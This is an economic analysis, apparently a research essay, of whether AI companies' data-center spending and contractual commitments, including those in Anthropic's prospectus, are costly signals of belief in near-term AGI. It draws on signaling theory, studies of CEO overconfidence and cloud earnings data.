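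Someone who doubts that AI companies are "signaling" has not refuted the argument from spending to belief. The argument works at least as well if the companies are ignoring the audience. It requires that the investment would be a bad one for a company skeptical of near-term AGI, and that the observer has a fair idea of the payoffs. But an observer who rewards companies for investing may create a new audience benefit. If lenders offer cheaper loans to any company that builds as a believer would, the next data center will be weaker evidence of belief than the last.

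Wachter and Wachter also calculated the implied boom separately for each company, and the results show how much the inference depends on assumptions about the firm. Amazon's spending implies that AI productivity has doubled, while Oracle's implies that it has risen about sixfold. Oracle's managers may be more optimistic than Amazon's, but some of the difference probably reflects where the two companies started. The method compares each company's recent spending with its capex in 2022, when Oracle spent far less than Amazon.

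### Evidence about the firm and evidence about AGI

Suppose an observer has correctly worked out that a firm's conviction is 50%. Whether the observer should now think AGI more likely depends on how the firm arrived at that figure.

One possibility is that the firm has private evidence about AGI. For example, a lab might see the results of its own experiments before anyone else does, with a one-in-three chance that they are promising and put the probability of AGI by the stated date at 50%, and a two-in-three chance that they are disappointing and put it at 5%. An outsider would start from the weighted average, 20%. If the lab builds the data center, the outsider can infer that the results were promising and should raise the estimate to 50%; otherwise, the outsider should lower it to 5%.

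Now suppose there are no secret results and every lab has read the same papers. A third of the labs are run by optimists, who read the evidence as a 50% chance of near-term AGI, and the rest by skeptics, who read it as 5%. Only the optimists build. The outsider can again tell which labs are believers, but has learned nothing about AGI and should stay at 20%.

The investment separates the two types perfectly in both cases, so the outsider can't tell from it which case is real. If the two cases seem equally likely beforehand, seeing a lab build should raise the outsider's estimate from 20% to 35%.

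The difference grows when several labs invest. A promising result at one lab multiplies the odds of early AGI by four, from 1:4 to 1:1. If a second lab has independent results and also builds, the odds rise to 4:1, and the outsider's estimate goes from 50% to 80%. A second lab that builds only out of optimism doesn't change the estimate.

Sarma and colleagues describe capital investment as "informed bets", which assumes that at least some of the difference between firms comes from information. Frontier labs do have information that outsiders lack. Sarma and colleagues think that the most important early sign of rapid progress is how much AI is speeding up AI research, and that the labs are best placed to measure this. But they also observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organizations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines,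 a disagreement that private information cannot explain.

Self-selection makes it easy to overestimate the role of information. If a hundred firms read the same evidence and their estimates ranged from 1% to 40%, those above 21% would build data centers and the others would not. An outsider who looked only at the builders would see confident, well-funded companies that broadly agreed, even though the typical estimate among all hundred firms might be 10%.

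### Overconfident chief executives

Economists have met the same problem in ordinary business. Chief executives who bet heavily on their own companies may know something the market doesn't, or they may only be optimistic. *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate 2004, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2005) presents a way to test which explanation is right.

Their method starts from the chief executive's personal finances. Large companies pay their chief executives partly in stock options, which give them the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Executives can't sell the options or bet against the company's shares, and their careers also depend on the company, so they carry far more of its risk than an ordinary investor. Once the share price has risen well above the fixed price, a cautious executive should use the options to buy shares and then sell them.

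Malmendier and Tate studied 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. In their main measure, they classed chief executives as overconfident if, at least twice, they still held options after five years even though the share price had been more than 67% above the exercise price. They also used two other measures of overconfidence: keeping options until the last year before expiry, and habitually buying more of the company's stock.

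Malmendier and Tate found that executives who held such options too long tended to do it again. Among executives who had never done so, 32% did at the next opportunity, compared with 64% of those who had done so once. This persistence is evidence against inside information as the explanation, because executives don't have good news every year.

Executives who waited to exercise their options because they had inside information should also have profited from waiting. Malmendier and Tate compared the late exercisers' returns with what they would have earned by exercising in the fifth year and investing the proceeds in the S&P 500 index. The average late exerciser beat the index only 45.86% of the time. Counted by individual option grants, though, slightly more than half did better than the index, and the mean gain was around 4 percentage points a year. But returns varied so widely that Malmendier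 and Tate saw no sign that these executives, on average, had inside information.

Malmendier and Tate then looked at how the same executives invested their companies' money. When cash flow rose by a dollar, companies with overconfident chief executives increased capital spending by about 23 cents more than other companies did. To check whether inside information explained this, Malmendier and Tate divided the overconfident executives into those who had always profited from waiting and those who had lost money at least once. Only ten had always profited, and the effect was just as large among the others, so inside information could not account for it.

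Malmendier and Tate also considered whether executives might hold on to their options as a signal to investors. They doubted it, partly because the financial press pays little attention to when executives exercise options. Also, if the signal had worked, investors would have learned what executives knew, and investment should then have depended less on cash flow, not more.

These results weaken the claim that people with "skin in the game" must be well informed. The executives in this study had a great deal at stake personally, and many were still too optimistic. Malmendier and Tate conclude that paying executives in stock does not solve the problem, since overconfident executives already believe they are acting in the shareholders' interest.

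Overconfidence also makes conviction harder to infer. Malmendier and Tate model an overconfident executive as someone who overestimates an investment's returns by a fixed percentage. If an AI firm overestimates both payoffs in the base case by 50%, it acts as if E were 600 and L were 30, and its threshold falls from 21% to 12%. A firm with a conviction of 15% would then invest, and an observer who used the true payoffs would wrongly infer a conviction of at least 21%.

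It is unclear how well the findings carry over to AGI. Malmendier and Tate measured executives' faith in their own skill, and they warn that their argument may not apply to optimism about outside events. The head of a frontier lab who thinks that lab will soon build AGI is making a claim about skill, while a hyperscaler executive who expects AGI soon, whoever builds it, is forecasting an outside event. Executives may be poor at such forecasts too. *Behavioral CEOs* (Malmendier and Tate, 2015), a review of later research, describes a ten-year survey in which chief financial officers gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's future return. The actual return fell within the range only 36% of the time.

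The same review shows why the original test can't settle the question for today's largest spenders. In data from 1996 to 2012, overconfidence made investment more sensitive to cash flow at companies with low credit ratings or none, but had no measurable effect at companies with investment-grade debt. The stronger companies may still have overinvested, because in Malmendier and Tate's model an overconfident executive with plenty of cash overinvests whether or not cash flow rises. To detect that directly, an economist would need to know how much the company should have invested, which is hard to establish outside of mergers.

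Some of the research in the review links overconfidence with more successful innovation, especially in competitive and innovative industries. This is a reason to expect optimists to lead AI companies, since a board might deliberately choose one.

Malmendier and Tate could check executives' judgment because options expire within about ten years and each executive made the choice several times. Forecasts of AGI have no such record yet, and Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. The test of persistence can be applied sooner. A firm that acts on private information should scale back its plans when its own results disappoint, as far as its contracts allow. If it plans to spend just as much after bad results as after good ones, its conviction more likely reflects temperament, and outsiders should give it little weight when forecasting AGI.

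## Investments that pay off whether or not AGI is near

Much of what AI companies build would find customers even if AGI never arrived. Businesses rent servers to run websites, store records and use today's AI models, and the same servers could later train or run AGI. In the base case, ordinary customers returned only 20 of the 100 that the data center cost. Suppose they would return 95 instead, with the other figures unchanged. The threshold belief falls to

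p* = (100 − 95) / (400 − 95)

or about 1.6%. The skeptic, who gives early AGI a 5% chance, now expects 0.05 × 400 + 0.95 × 95, or about 110, and builds. The believer expects about 248 and also builds. An observer who sees one of them break ground can't tell which it is.

The table shows how each firm's expected profit or loss changes with the late payoff.

| Late payoff L | Threshold p* | Skeptic (5%) | Believer (50%) | Who invests |
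|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21% | −61 | +110 | only the believer |
| 50 | 14% | −32.5 | +125 | only the believer |
| 80 | 6% | −4 | +140 | only the believer |
| 95 | 1.6% | +10 | +147.5 | both |
| 105 | none | +20 | +152.5 | both |

A firm that thinks early AGI is very unlikely will still invest in a data center once L, the payoff without early AGI on a cost of 100, passes about 84. It will therefore accept a loss of up to about 16% if early AGI doesn't arrive. If L is 100 or more, investing requires no minimum belief in early AGI, because even a firm that is certain AGI is far off gets its money back.

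When L is 95, even a cautious firm that counts every dollar lost as two still has a threshold of only about 3%, because it acts as if it were risking 10 to win 300.

### Expensive, but no harder for a skeptic

An investment that pays off whether or not AGI is near is not cheap talk in the strict sense. A $100 billion data center is publicly visible, and it affects the firm's profits even if nobody sees it.

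The investment resembles cheap talk because a non-believer loses nothing by imitating a believer. The skeptic in the example even gains 10. An observer should therefore give the investment no more weight than a press release as evidence of a short timeline. The $100 billion figure is misleading because it is the gross cost, and only a net loss deters a skeptic.

This kind of pooling is harder to break than the pooling in Spence's job market, which depended on what the employer would think of anyone who left the pool. Here each firm builds because the data center is profitable, so the skeptic would build whatever the audience believed. If the audience rewards builders, the skeptic gets that reward too.

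### Evidence of a different belief

An investment that doesn't separate firms by their view of AGI may still separate them by how much demand they expect for ordinary AI services, because the late payoff L depends on that demand. Suppose L is 120 if demand is strong and 20 if it is weak. A firm that gives strong demand a 75% chance expects an L of 95, while a firm that gives it a 25% chance expects 45. Combining these two views of demand with the two views of AGI gives four kinds of firm.

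| Chance of early AGI | Chance of strong ordinary demand | Expected profit or loss | Builds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | −37 | no |
| 5% | 75% | +10 | yes |
| 50% | 25% | +122.5 | yes |
| 50% | 75% | +147.5 | yes |

Among firms that think early AGI is unlikely, all and only those that expect strong demand for ordinary AI build. An observer who already knew that a firm was skeptical of early AGI could therefore read its investment as a costly signal that it expects such demand.

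Suppose the four kinds are equally common and the observer doesn't know what a firm believes about AGI or about ordinary demand. Two of the three kinds that build are AGI believers, so seeing a firm build raises the probability that it is a believer from 50% to 67%. If the observer then learns that the firm expects strong ordinary demand, the probability drops back to 50%, because such firms build whatever they think of AGI. Statisticians call this explaining away. If the observer instead learns that the firm expects weak demand, the firm must be a believer.

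How strongly AI spending indicates belief in near-term AGI therefore depends on whether the companies could reasonably expect ordinary customers to pay for it. The amount of spending matters because firms serve the most profitable customers first, so each additional data center earns less from ordinary demand. Suppose a firm can build three data centers that cost 100 each. Each returns 400 with early AGI, but without it they return 95, 60 and 20. They break even if the probability of early AGI is 1.6%, 12% and 21%, respectively. The skeptic builds only the first, while the believer builds all three. An observer who knew how much capacity ordinary demand could fill would treat only the excess as evidence of belief in AGI. People who infer such belief from the spending think the excess is enormous.

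### How much better AI has to get

Wachter and Wachter derive their estimate of a 2.7-fold rise in AI productivity from a model that divides the economy into an AI sector, which owns the five companies' capital, and everything else. Each sector's output depends on its capital K and its productivity z:

output = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

Each extra data center adds less than the one before, so a firm has a best amount of capital to own. In this model, that amount is proportional to the firm's productivity. To infer productivity from spending, Wachter and Wachter assume that the last dollar invested has a net present value of zero, meaning it earns exactly the return that investors require. They consider this assumption conservative, because companies that expected to earn more than that would need a larger rise in productivity.

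The starting point is 2022, when the five companies spent $155 billion. Wachter and Wachter assume that this sum only replaced old equipment and that a quarter of the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete each year. The companies must then have owned 155/0.25, or $620 billion, of capital. If productivity rises by a factor x, they want 620x. From 2024 to 2027 they would spend 155 to replace the first year's losses, 620(x − 1) to expand, and a quarter of 620x in each of the next three years to maintain the larger stock. Actual and projected spending for the four years comes to $2,452 billion, so

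155 + 620(x − 1) + 465x = 2,452

and x is about 2.7. The required return doesn't appear in the equation, because it affects the capital that firms want before and after the rise in the same proportion.

A 2.7-fold rise in the AI sector's productivity is far more than some economists expect. Wachter and Wachter contrast it with Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7 percentage points to the whole economy's productivity over ten years. Executives who agreed with Acemoglu would have had no good reason to approve these budgets.

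But the rise is also far smaller than the one AGI would bring. On Wachter and Wachter's figures, Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses" would multiply the AI sector's output by another 22, making it about 60 times as large as before the boom. A company could expect the 2.7-fold rise and still think a 60-fold rise absurd.

Wachter and Wachter's scenarios for the years after 2027 illustrate the same point. They assume a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold boom in 2029 and again in 2030.

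| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | AI's share of output | Gain in GDP | AI capital, $ trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% | 1.8 |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% | 4.7 |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% | 12.8 |

The model assigns all the investment up to 2027 to the original boom, so this investment breaks even in the moderate scenario. In that scenario, AI grows from about 3% of output into a large industry, and the rest of the economy carries on much as before. Wachter and Wachter set the probability of a boom at 50% because that represents the greatest uncertainty about whether one occurs. The probabilities in the table don't come from the spending, so the paper isn't evidence that the companies see a 25% chance of a singularity.

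The factor of 2.7 is uncertain. Wachter and Wachter get 2.2 if AI capital loses 15% of its value a year instead of 25%. In slides for a talk, they note that allowing for the concentration of spending in the later years raises the factor to between 3.4 and 5. It also rises if some of the 2022 spending had nothing to do with AI. If half of it went on things like warehouses, and that half continued unchanged, the same equation gives about 4.4. But some of the spending may anticipate booms that haven't happened yet, which would lower the estimate.

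These figures describe what managers would have to believe. Wachter and Wachter stress that the managers may be wrong, and cite the fiber-optic networks that companies built in the late 1990s for demand that didn't come, as well as the possibility that AI stops improving with scale. Such a bubble would mean that managers had misjudged AI's productivity, but it would not show that they had been expecting AGI.

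Spending after 2030 would be a better test of what the companies believe. In the moderate scenario, they would then need to spend only about $440 billion a year, less than 60% of the 2026 forecast, mostly to replace old equipment. If they were still spending a trillion dollars a year, ordinary growth in AI would explain the spending much less well.

### What the equipment must earn

The same model gives the income the companies need. If they want 2.7 times their original $620 billion of capital, they will own about $1.67 trillion of it. Each year they have to cover:

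- 25% depreciation: $417 billion
- a 15% return to investors: $250 billion

The total is about $667 billion a year after subtracting running costs such as electricity and staff. Wachter and Wachter's slides give $680 billion for the moderate scenario, with a small allowance for later booms.

Slower depreciation barely lowers the earnings the companies need, because more of the capital survives and investors want a return on it. At 15% depreciation and a factor of 2.2, the companies would own about $2.3 trillion and need to earn roughly $690 billion a year. The timing of the spending matters more. The $1.67 trillion assumes the companies caught up at the start of the period. Adding each year's spending as it happens and deducting a quarter of the stock each year gives about $2.2 trillion at the end of 2027, on which the companies would have to earn about $865 billion a year.

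These sums are huge, but their size alone doesn't show that only AGI could produce them. Suppose that AI can help with work for which American employers pay $8.5 trillion a year, and that data center owners collect a third of what their customers save. For the owners to receive $667 billion, AI would have to save customers $2 trillion, or 24% of that pay.

It would be astonishing if AI saved 24% of working time by the end of the decade, but that AI still wouldn't be AGI, which by definition could do nearly all of the work. With a 24% saving, an accountant would finish five days' work in a little under four. Someone could expect that and still think firms will need accountants for another fifty years.

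The 24% is also too high, because the $667 billion includes income that the companies were already earning. At the same rates, their original $620 billion of capital had to earn $248 billion a year, and in the model it did so before the boom. The additional income is therefore about $420 billion, which requires a saving of 15%. Sales abroad and extra advertising revenue would reduce that percentage further.

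Much depends on the share of the savings that data center owners keep.

| Share kept by owners | Saving needed for an extra $420 billion a year |
|---|---|
| one third | 15% of pay |
| one fifth | 25% |
| one tenth | 49% |
| one twentieth | 99% |

If owners keep only a twentieth of the value that AI creates, AI has to save almost the whole wage bill for the investment to pay off, and it begins to look reasonable to infer that the investment depends on AGI. So anyone who makes that inference needs to show that owners will keep very little of the value.

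Competition is the most likely reason that frontier labs' investments might need AGI to pay off. If rival models, including ones anyone can download, catch up with the labs' own, prices could fall until nobody makes much profit. On this view, the leaders can stay far enough ahead to profit only if they reach AGI.

That is a serious worry for companies that sell access to models. It is less serious for companies that rent out servers, because the rival models need servers too, and cheaper AI may lead customers to use more of it. Competition could also eliminate the profits from AGI, in which case E would be small and a belief in AGI wouldn't explain the spending either.

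### The buildout that only AGI could justify

Wachter and Wachter estimate a productivity gain, whereas Cahn thought only AGI could justify some proposals, including talk of building 100 or even 250 gigawatts of data centers. A gigawatt is roughly the electrical output of a large nuclear reactor.

Wachter and Wachter's scenarios provide a rough check. They use a cost of $12.5 billion per gigawatt, but Wachter and Wachter also cite an estimate of up to $40 billion by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh.

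| Proposed capacity | Cost at $12.5 billion per gigawatt | Cost at $40 billion per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigawatts | $1.25 trillion | $4 trillion |
| 250 gigawatts | $3.1 trillion | $10 trillion |

At the lower cost, 100 gigawatts fits within the $1.8 trillion of capital that the moderate scenario supports. At the higher cost, 250 gigawatts would need something like the singularity scenario. So Cahn's claim is plausible for the largest proposals at the highest prices, and much weaker for the smaller ones. The claim is also about announcements, which are much closer to cheap talk than a finished data center is, because a company that mentions 250 gigawatts has spent nothing on them yet.

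Cahn considered the possibility that computing power will be valuable whatever happens, so that a company can safely stockpile it. In the model's terms, this is the claim that L is high. He thought this argument tenuous because the equipment loses value quickly. He also exempted Microsoft and Amazon from his conclusion, and named Oracle, Meta and the data center company CoreWeave as companies whose strategy only AGI could explain.

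20VC's *Sequoia Partner, David Cahn* (2025) introduces Cahn as a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital who has led investments in several AI startups. In Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026*, he says that companies selling AI applications benefit from the falling cost of computing. An excess of data centers might therefore help some of the companies he backs. This interest doesn't make him wrong, but being an investor gives him no special authority on what Oracle's or Meta's managers believe. He expects those who hope for a rapid takeoff to be disappointed, and thinks AI will transform the economy through slower, harder work.

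More recently, Cahn (2026) estimated in *AI's $1.5T Question* how much revenue would justify the hyperscalers' spending on data centers. He takes the roughly $750 billion that forecasters expect them to spend in 2026 and doubles it, to allow for a 50% margin shared between the data center's owner and the company selling the AI product. By this estimate, end customers must pay $1.5 trillion over the equipment's lifetime to justify a single year of spending. His equivalent figure was $200 billion in September 2023 and $840 billion in June 2025. If the companies spent $750 billion every year, customers would eventually have to pay $1.5 trillion every year.

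But Cahn also sees a clearer way to earn that money than when he began, mainly because of AI coding. In 2025 he put Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $5 billion, and by July 2026 the rumored figure was $60 billion. That is still a small part of $1.5 trillion, and it is revenue rather than profit, but the growth shows how quickly customers can start paying for AI that is not AGI.

### What data centers earn now

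Cloud computing results are the best public evidence about L, because the companies earn all of their current income without AGI. The figures in the table cover the quarter to September 2026 and come from *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026). AWS is Amazon's cloud division and Azure is Microsoft's.

| | Revenue, $ billion | Growth over a year | Operating income, $ billion |
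|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 46.0 | 39% | 17.8 |
| Azure | 33.2 | 48% | not published |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 103% | 11.1 |

Companies spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure that quarter, 55% more than a year earlier. Profits are growing faster than sales, with operating income up 55% at AWS and 209% at Google Cloud. IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026), a Spanish-language report, calculates that Google Cloud's operating margin rose from 23.7% to 36.2%. It also quotes Andy Jassy saying that customers use new capacity almost as fast as Amazon adds it. Jassy has an interest in saying so, but AWS's results would be hard to explain if its data centers were idle.

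Some of the growth clearly comes from ordinary uses of AI. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reports that the number of customers paying by usage for Microsoft's Copilot assistant grew by more than 75% in one quarter. Use of paid credits for AI agents on GitHub, Microsoft's service for programmers, more than doubled. Other growth is less relevant to the return on data centers because it comes from selling machines rather than renting them out. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'*, notes that sales of complete systems built around Google's own AI chips contributed meaningfully to its growth.

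Cash flow looks worse. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reports that Alphabet had record capital spending of $51.4 billion and free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) adds that this was the company's second negative quarter in a row, and that it raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion by selling shares. The Daily Upside's *Microsoft Remains the Adult in the AI Room* reports that Microsoft had $18.6 billion of free cash flow. But free cash flow deducts the whole price of a server in the quarter when the company pays for it, while customers pay rent on it over several years. If a company is growing fast enough, its free cash flow will be negative even when its investments are very profitable.

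A fairer test compares profits with capital. By Wachter and Wachter's method, applied to Amazon and Alphabet alone, the two companies owned about $540 billion of capital at the end of 2025 and will own about $820 billion at the end of 2026. A 15% return would be $81 billion on the first sum and $124 billion on the second. AWS and Google Cloud together earned $28.9 billion of operating income in the latest quarter, or $116 billion at an annual rate. By this measure, the capital already earns roughly what investors require, without AGI. The comparison also understates the return, because it counts Amazon's warehouses and Google's search servers as capital but leaves out their profits.

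It is generous in other respects. Cloud profits include services that have little to do with AI. Reported profits also depend on how long the companies say their servers last. Microsoft and Alphabet lengthened the assumed life from four years to six in 2022 and 2023, which reduced their annual depreciation charges. Amazon also lengthened it, but in 2025 it cut the assumed life of some equipment from six years back to five because AI technology was changing so quickly. If all of Amazon's and Alphabet's capital lost a quarter of its value each year, rather than the sixth that a six-year life implies, their combined cloud profit could be about half the reported figure, and the return would be well below 15%.

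Today's income could also disappear in exactly the case that L describes. Frontier labs rent a lot of computing, and they pay for some of it with money from investors who hope for AGI. If AGI came to seem remote, those investors might stop paying, and the labs might stop renting. Contracts offer some protection. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue* puts Microsoft's contracted future revenue at $677 billion, 73% more than a year before, though its value depends on whether customers can pay and whether they can cancel. The evidence on profits also concerns data centers that are already running. The next trillion dollars' worth will need new customers, who may pay less.

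At least one insider doubts that ordinary revenue is enough. Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google's AI unit DeepMind, told a conference that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that automatically creates better AI, is a "key part of the investment thesis" (Efrati, *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On 'RSI'*). According to The Next Web, he also admitted that today's revenue can't justify the spending and warned of a possible "air pocket". His admission deserves some weight, since a company that needs investors' money gains little from admitting a shortfall. But equipment that will earn money until the 2030s shouldn't be judged against today's revenue, especially when Google Cloud's sales have doubled in a year. Alphabet itself attributed its cloud growth to customer demand when speaking to investors.

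The evidence is hard to reconcile with an L of 20, but it doesn't establish an L of 95, particularly for capacity the companies have yet to build. The inference depends on the L that managers expected when they approved the money, which an outsider can only estimate. Suppose an observer thinks it 70% likely that a firm expected an L of 95 and 30% likely that it expected 20. A believer would build in either case, but a skeptic would build only if it expected 95, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Seeing the firm build raises the probability that it is a believer from 50% to 59%. For a firm with few paying customers, the observer might think an expected L of 95 only 20% likely. The ratio would then be 5 and the probability 83%, so a dollar spent by a company with weak cloud sales is better evidence of belief in AGI than a dollar spent by Amazon.

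## Binding commitments and who bears the loss

In the running example, the firm pays 100 up front from its own funds, so it bears the whole loss if AGI comes late. But companies plan to spend most of the sums reported in the news over many years, can cancel some of the contracts, and get much of the money from lenders and suppliers.

### Four ways a commitment can cost something

Governments also make promises that others have reason to doubt, and political scientists have studied what makes them believable. James Fearon distinguished sinking costs from tying hands in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), and Kai Quek added two more mechanisms in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021). Patell and Guest use all four in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) to examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The mechanisms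 differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether its later behavior changes that cost.

| | Later behavior doesn't change the bill | Later behavior changes the bill |
|---|---|---|
| The sender pays now | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| The sender pays later | Installment cost | Tied hands |

A government that mobilizes troops sinks a cost, because it can't get the money back. If it builds a military base abroad, the yearly upkeep is an installment cost. A leader who publicly promises not to attack ties her hands, since she loses reputation only if she breaks the promise. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost for a government that threatens war. It pays for them up front, but recovers part of the expense through lower losses if it fights.

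Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs can't demonstrate restraint, because an aggressive state has even more to gain than a peaceful one from being trusted until it is strong enough to attack. A data center can signal belief in near-term AGI because believers expect to recover more of its cost than skeptics do. In this respect it resembles a reducible cost, except that how much the firm recovers depends mainly on whether AGI arrives, not on how the firm behaves.

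Patell and Guest warn that sums which look large today might seem trivial after AI has made a country much richer, so the threat of losing them might not restrain it. This weakens a promise of restraint, but it makes costs due far in the future useful to an observer who wants to know a firm's timeline. A firm that expects AGI to make it rich by 2030 has little reason to fear a bill due in 2035, while a firm that doubts this must expect to pay the bill out of ordinary income.

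### From announcements to finished data centers

An announcement is close to cheap talk, although it may tie a company's hands slightly if dropping the plan would be embarrassing. A letter of intent records what two parties hope to agree on, and usually leaves both free to walk away. An option gives a company the right to buy capacity later at a set price, and its fee is a sunk cost. A take-or-pay contract imposes installment costs, because the buyer owes each payment whether or not it uses the capacity. Money already spent on a data center is sunk, except for what the owner can recover by renting out or selling the equipment.

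Each of these could appear in a headline as a $100 billion commitment. The table evaluates them under the base case, in which a data center costs 100 and returns 400 with early AGI and 20 without it. It assumes the firm learns whether AGI is coming before having to decide whether to exercise the option or cancel the contract. The option costs 5, and the cancelable contract obliges the firm to take a tenth of the capacity.

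| Commitment | Loss if AGI comes late | Profit if AGI comes early | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement or letter of intent | about 0 | 300 | about 0% |
| Option | 5 | 295 | 1.7% |
| Cancelable contract | 8 | 300 | 2.6% |
| Take-or-pay contract | 80 | 300 | 21% |
| Finished data center | 80 | 300 | 21% |

A skeptic with a conviction of 5% would make any of the first three commitments and refuse the last two.

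OpenAI's plans are a useful test of how much an announcement binds a company. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a project to invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years. It did not intend to pay for all of this itself, and CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) lists SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX as the partners expected to share the cost. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026, according to CNBC, OpenAI was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030.

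The last two figures cover different periods. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion over eight years would come to about $900 billion by the end of 2030, so the later plan is about a third smaller, unless OpenAI had always meant to spend most of the money after 2030. OpenAI's conviction about AGI probably didn't fall by a third in three months, so it's likely that neither figure tracked that conviction closely. Signed contracts backed part of the larger sum, but the total could still change by hundreds of billions of dollars without any visible penalty.

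A letter of intent proved almost as easy to revise. In September 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia signed one to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. Nvidia warned its shareholders that a final agreement might never follow, and in February 2026 it agreed to invest $30 billion instead. Other plans depend on a third party's consent. The Information reported that the chip company Broadcom would finance the production of chips for OpenAI only if Microsoft agreed to buy roughly 40% of them. Until Microsoft agreed, the plan was evidence of what OpenAI wanted but not of anyone's willingness to bear a loss.

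### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's contracts are harder to revise, and the company had to describe them when it sold shares to the public. It published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, amended it on November 2 and November 10, and listed on Nasdaq later that month. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so a prospectus constrains a company more than an interview does.

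CNA described the main contracts from a confidential draft in September, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026) gives the amounts in the November version. The end dates in the table come from the draft.

| Supplier | September draft, $ billion | November, $ billion | Ends | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chip leases) | 161.2 | 161.2 | – | only if there is a default |
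| Google | at least 111.1 | at least 121.3 | July 2033 | no, it must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | at least 110 | at least 110 | April 2036 | only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | at least 47.2 | May 2033 | only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceX | up to 84.5 | up to 120.5 | 2029 | yes, with 90 days' notice |

The Amazon contract is take-or-pay. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that if Anthropic buys less than $110 billion of cloud services by April 2036, it must pay Amazon the difference.

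The SpaceX contract is closer to an option. Under the original terms, which Willison (2026) quotes from SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side could leave with 90 days' notice. Payments over the full term would have totaled about $45 billion, but Anthropic could have left after paying less than $4 billion. The deal has since grown, and Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that Anthropic can cancel it starting in 2027.

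A cancelable contract reveals little when a company signs it, but it can reveal more later. Patell and Guest point out that a sender's type may change, because the people in charge change or change their minds. Anthropic's payments to Amazon in 2034 will not be evidence of its conviction that year, since it will have no choice about making them. But once Anthropic is free to leave SpaceX, each month it stays will show that it still thinks the capacity is worth the price.

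Press reports have given several totals for Anthropic's commitments, and each counts something different.

- **$518 billion** is the minimum that Anthropic's September draft expected it to spend with six partners over a decade. CNA reports that about 80% of this was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use.
- **$750 billion** is a Wall Street Journal estimate of potential spending. According to EconoTimes' *WSJ Reports Anthropic's Potential AI Computing Spend Could Reach $750 Billion* (2026), it includes deals that Anthropic was still negotiating. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives the same maximum for at least $475 billion of cloud purchases plus leases of chips.
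- **$807 billion** is the most that the contracts listed in the October prospectus could cost. Muppidi and Hirsch credit this tally to The New York Times, whereas IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) credits it to MarketWatch and warns that it mixes fixed commitments with possible spending.
- **$900.9 billion** is Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases in the November 10 amendment. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) notes that some of these payments run until 2045, so the figure isn't directly comparable with a ten-year estimate.

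The increases at Google, Microsoft and SpaceX in the table come to about $62 billion, and part of that is cancelable. The $383 billion difference between the first and last totals, which are six weeks apart, therefore overstates Anthropic's new commitments.

Even the $900.9 billion includes some money that Anthropic may never have to pay. The previous amendment gave a total of $895.4 billion, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of it was subject to conditions or termination rights, leaving about $682 billion that was not. But the total omits contracts without a fixed price. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that these could cost another $150 billion to $175 billion.

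### Would a skeptic have signed?

Anthropic's promise to pay $682 billion would be strong evidence of belief in AGI if revenue from ordinary customers could not cover it. The company made much of that promise when its sales were still small. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) puts its long-term commitments at over $417 billion by early 2026, about ninety times its 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. Anthropic would not have signed such contracts without expecting extraordinary growth.

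Much of that growth came within months. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. Observer reports that the company spent 58% of that revenue on computing and had an operating loss equal to 3% of it. On those figures, it would have broken even had it spent about 55% on computing.

Future payments will be much larger. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030, so its payments after the first year average about $117 billion a year. To pay that from 55% of revenue, it needs sales of about $213 billion a year, roughly three times the current rate. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) similarly estimates that the five largest deals will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity.

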